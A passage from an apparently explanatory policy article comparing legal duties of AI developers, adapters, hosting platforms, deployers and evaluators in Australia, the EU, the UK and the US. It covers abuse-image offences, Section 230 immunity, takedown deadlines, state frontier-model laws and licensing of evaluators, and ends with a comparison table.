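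The Omnibus's ban on systems that make child abuse material doesn't apply where national law allows the activity, and the recitals mention testing whether a system complies. But each country has to give testers that permission, much as the UK plans to do with its authorised testers.

### The UK's offence for models built to make abuse images

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool, including an AI model, made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. When the government first proposed the offence, it announced a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in the version of the act published in late August 2026.

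The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model. A LoRA trained on abuse images would clearly qualify, but a general image generator that could produce such images if misused would not, however poor its safeguards. This is fair to developers, but it means the police must prove a purpose. They could sometimes do so without running the model, by using the training data, the file names or the uploader's messages. When those are missing, they will need one of the authorised testers.

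The offence doesn't require anyone to test a model in advance. A duty to check in advance comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services that let users share content to assess the risk of illegal material. Unlike the EU's duty to assess wider risks, this duty applies to small services as well as large ones. The act defines content to include data of any kind, so a platform for sharing model files is probably covered. But the assessment concerns the service as a whole, so a platform could complete it without running any of the models it hosts.

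### Host immunity in the United States

US federal law requires the least of hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A woman who sues a platform over a model of herself would probably lose if the platform only stored the file, even if she had reported the model months earlier. A European host that was still storing the model months after her report would have lost its protection.

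The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes, so prosecutors could still charge a platform that knowingly distributed child abuse images. It also doesn't cover intellectual property claims, which is why platforms respond to copyright notices. And it only protects a service from liability for information provided by others. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of that content.

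That last limit could matter a great deal for platforms that run models. If a visitor uses a browser demo on the platform's servers to turn someone's photograph into a fake nude, the uploader supplied the model, the visitor supplied the photograph and the request, and the platform's computers made the picture. A court might decide that the platform helped to create it. This legal uncertainty gives platforms a reason to switch off demos of doubtful models while leaving the files in place. That would reduce casual misuse, but the platform would no longer see how people use the model.

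Congress has added one firm duty. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Shultz and colleagues contrast this deadline, and a similar one in the UK, with the EU's lack of one. If the act covers a platform that hosts models, the duty would apply to a sample picture on a model's page but not to the model that made it. The platform could therefore comply in full and still let people use the model to make new pictures of the same person.

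### State laws and the argument over licensing evaluators

The states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents.

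California adds the computing power a developer uses to modify someone else's model to the computing power used in the original training. A large company that adapts a leading open-weight model could therefore be covered in California even if the EU's one-third test would exclude it. A hobbyist wouldn't be covered, because California's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold. Neither law imposes duties on hosting platforms.

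At the federal level, testing under Executive Order 14409 remains voluntary, and Congress is divided over who should be allowed to carry out any mandatory checks. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

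The case for licensing evaluators is strongest when a developer chooses its own. A developer that wants a good result can look for a lenient evaluator, and the public can't easily tell a lenient evaluator from a strict one. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate body license evaluators and review their work. But few organisations can test leading models well, and a slow or expensive licence could leave even fewer. A government that disliked an evaluator's findings could also threaten to withdraw the evaluator's licence.

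It seems reasonable to require evaluators to hold a licence before their reports can satisfy a developer's legal duty, much as company accounts need a qualified auditor. But requiring a licence for any testing would be a mistake, particularly for open-weight models. AI Forensics needed no official permission to test Hugging Face's most prominent image tools, and it might never have tried under a strict licensing rule.

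### The duties side by side

The table covers only the laws discussed above and leaves out voluntary promises. An asterisk marks rules that were not yet in force, or not known to be in use, as of the latest date given above.

| Party | Australia | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial developer | Test regularly, if it runs a service that could make child abuse or pro-terror material | Document general-purpose models, with relief for open-source ones; evaluate those with systemic risk | Not build a model for child abuse images* | In California, and soon New York*, the largest must publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
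| Adapter | Take steps against misuse before uploading, under the platform's terms | Document its own change, if it passes the one-third test | Not adapt a model for child abuse images* | As for developers, if large enough |
| Hosting platform | Set and enforce terms, deter misuse, act on known misuse and take reports | Act on precise notices; assess wider risks only if very large | Assess the risk of illegal content; remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours; largely immune otherwise |
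| Deployer | Test regularly, if its app could make child abuse or pro-terror material | Not supply or use undressing tools; check high-risk systems from December 2027* | Assess the risk of illegal content, if users can share it | No general duty to test |
| Outside evaluator | No formal role | Can alert the AI Office, if on the scientific panel | Can test for child abuse images, if authorised* | No federal licence needed so far |
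| Regulator | Can demand compliance reports and seek penalties | Can evaluate general-purpose models itself | Can authorise testers* | Tests models that developers volunteer |
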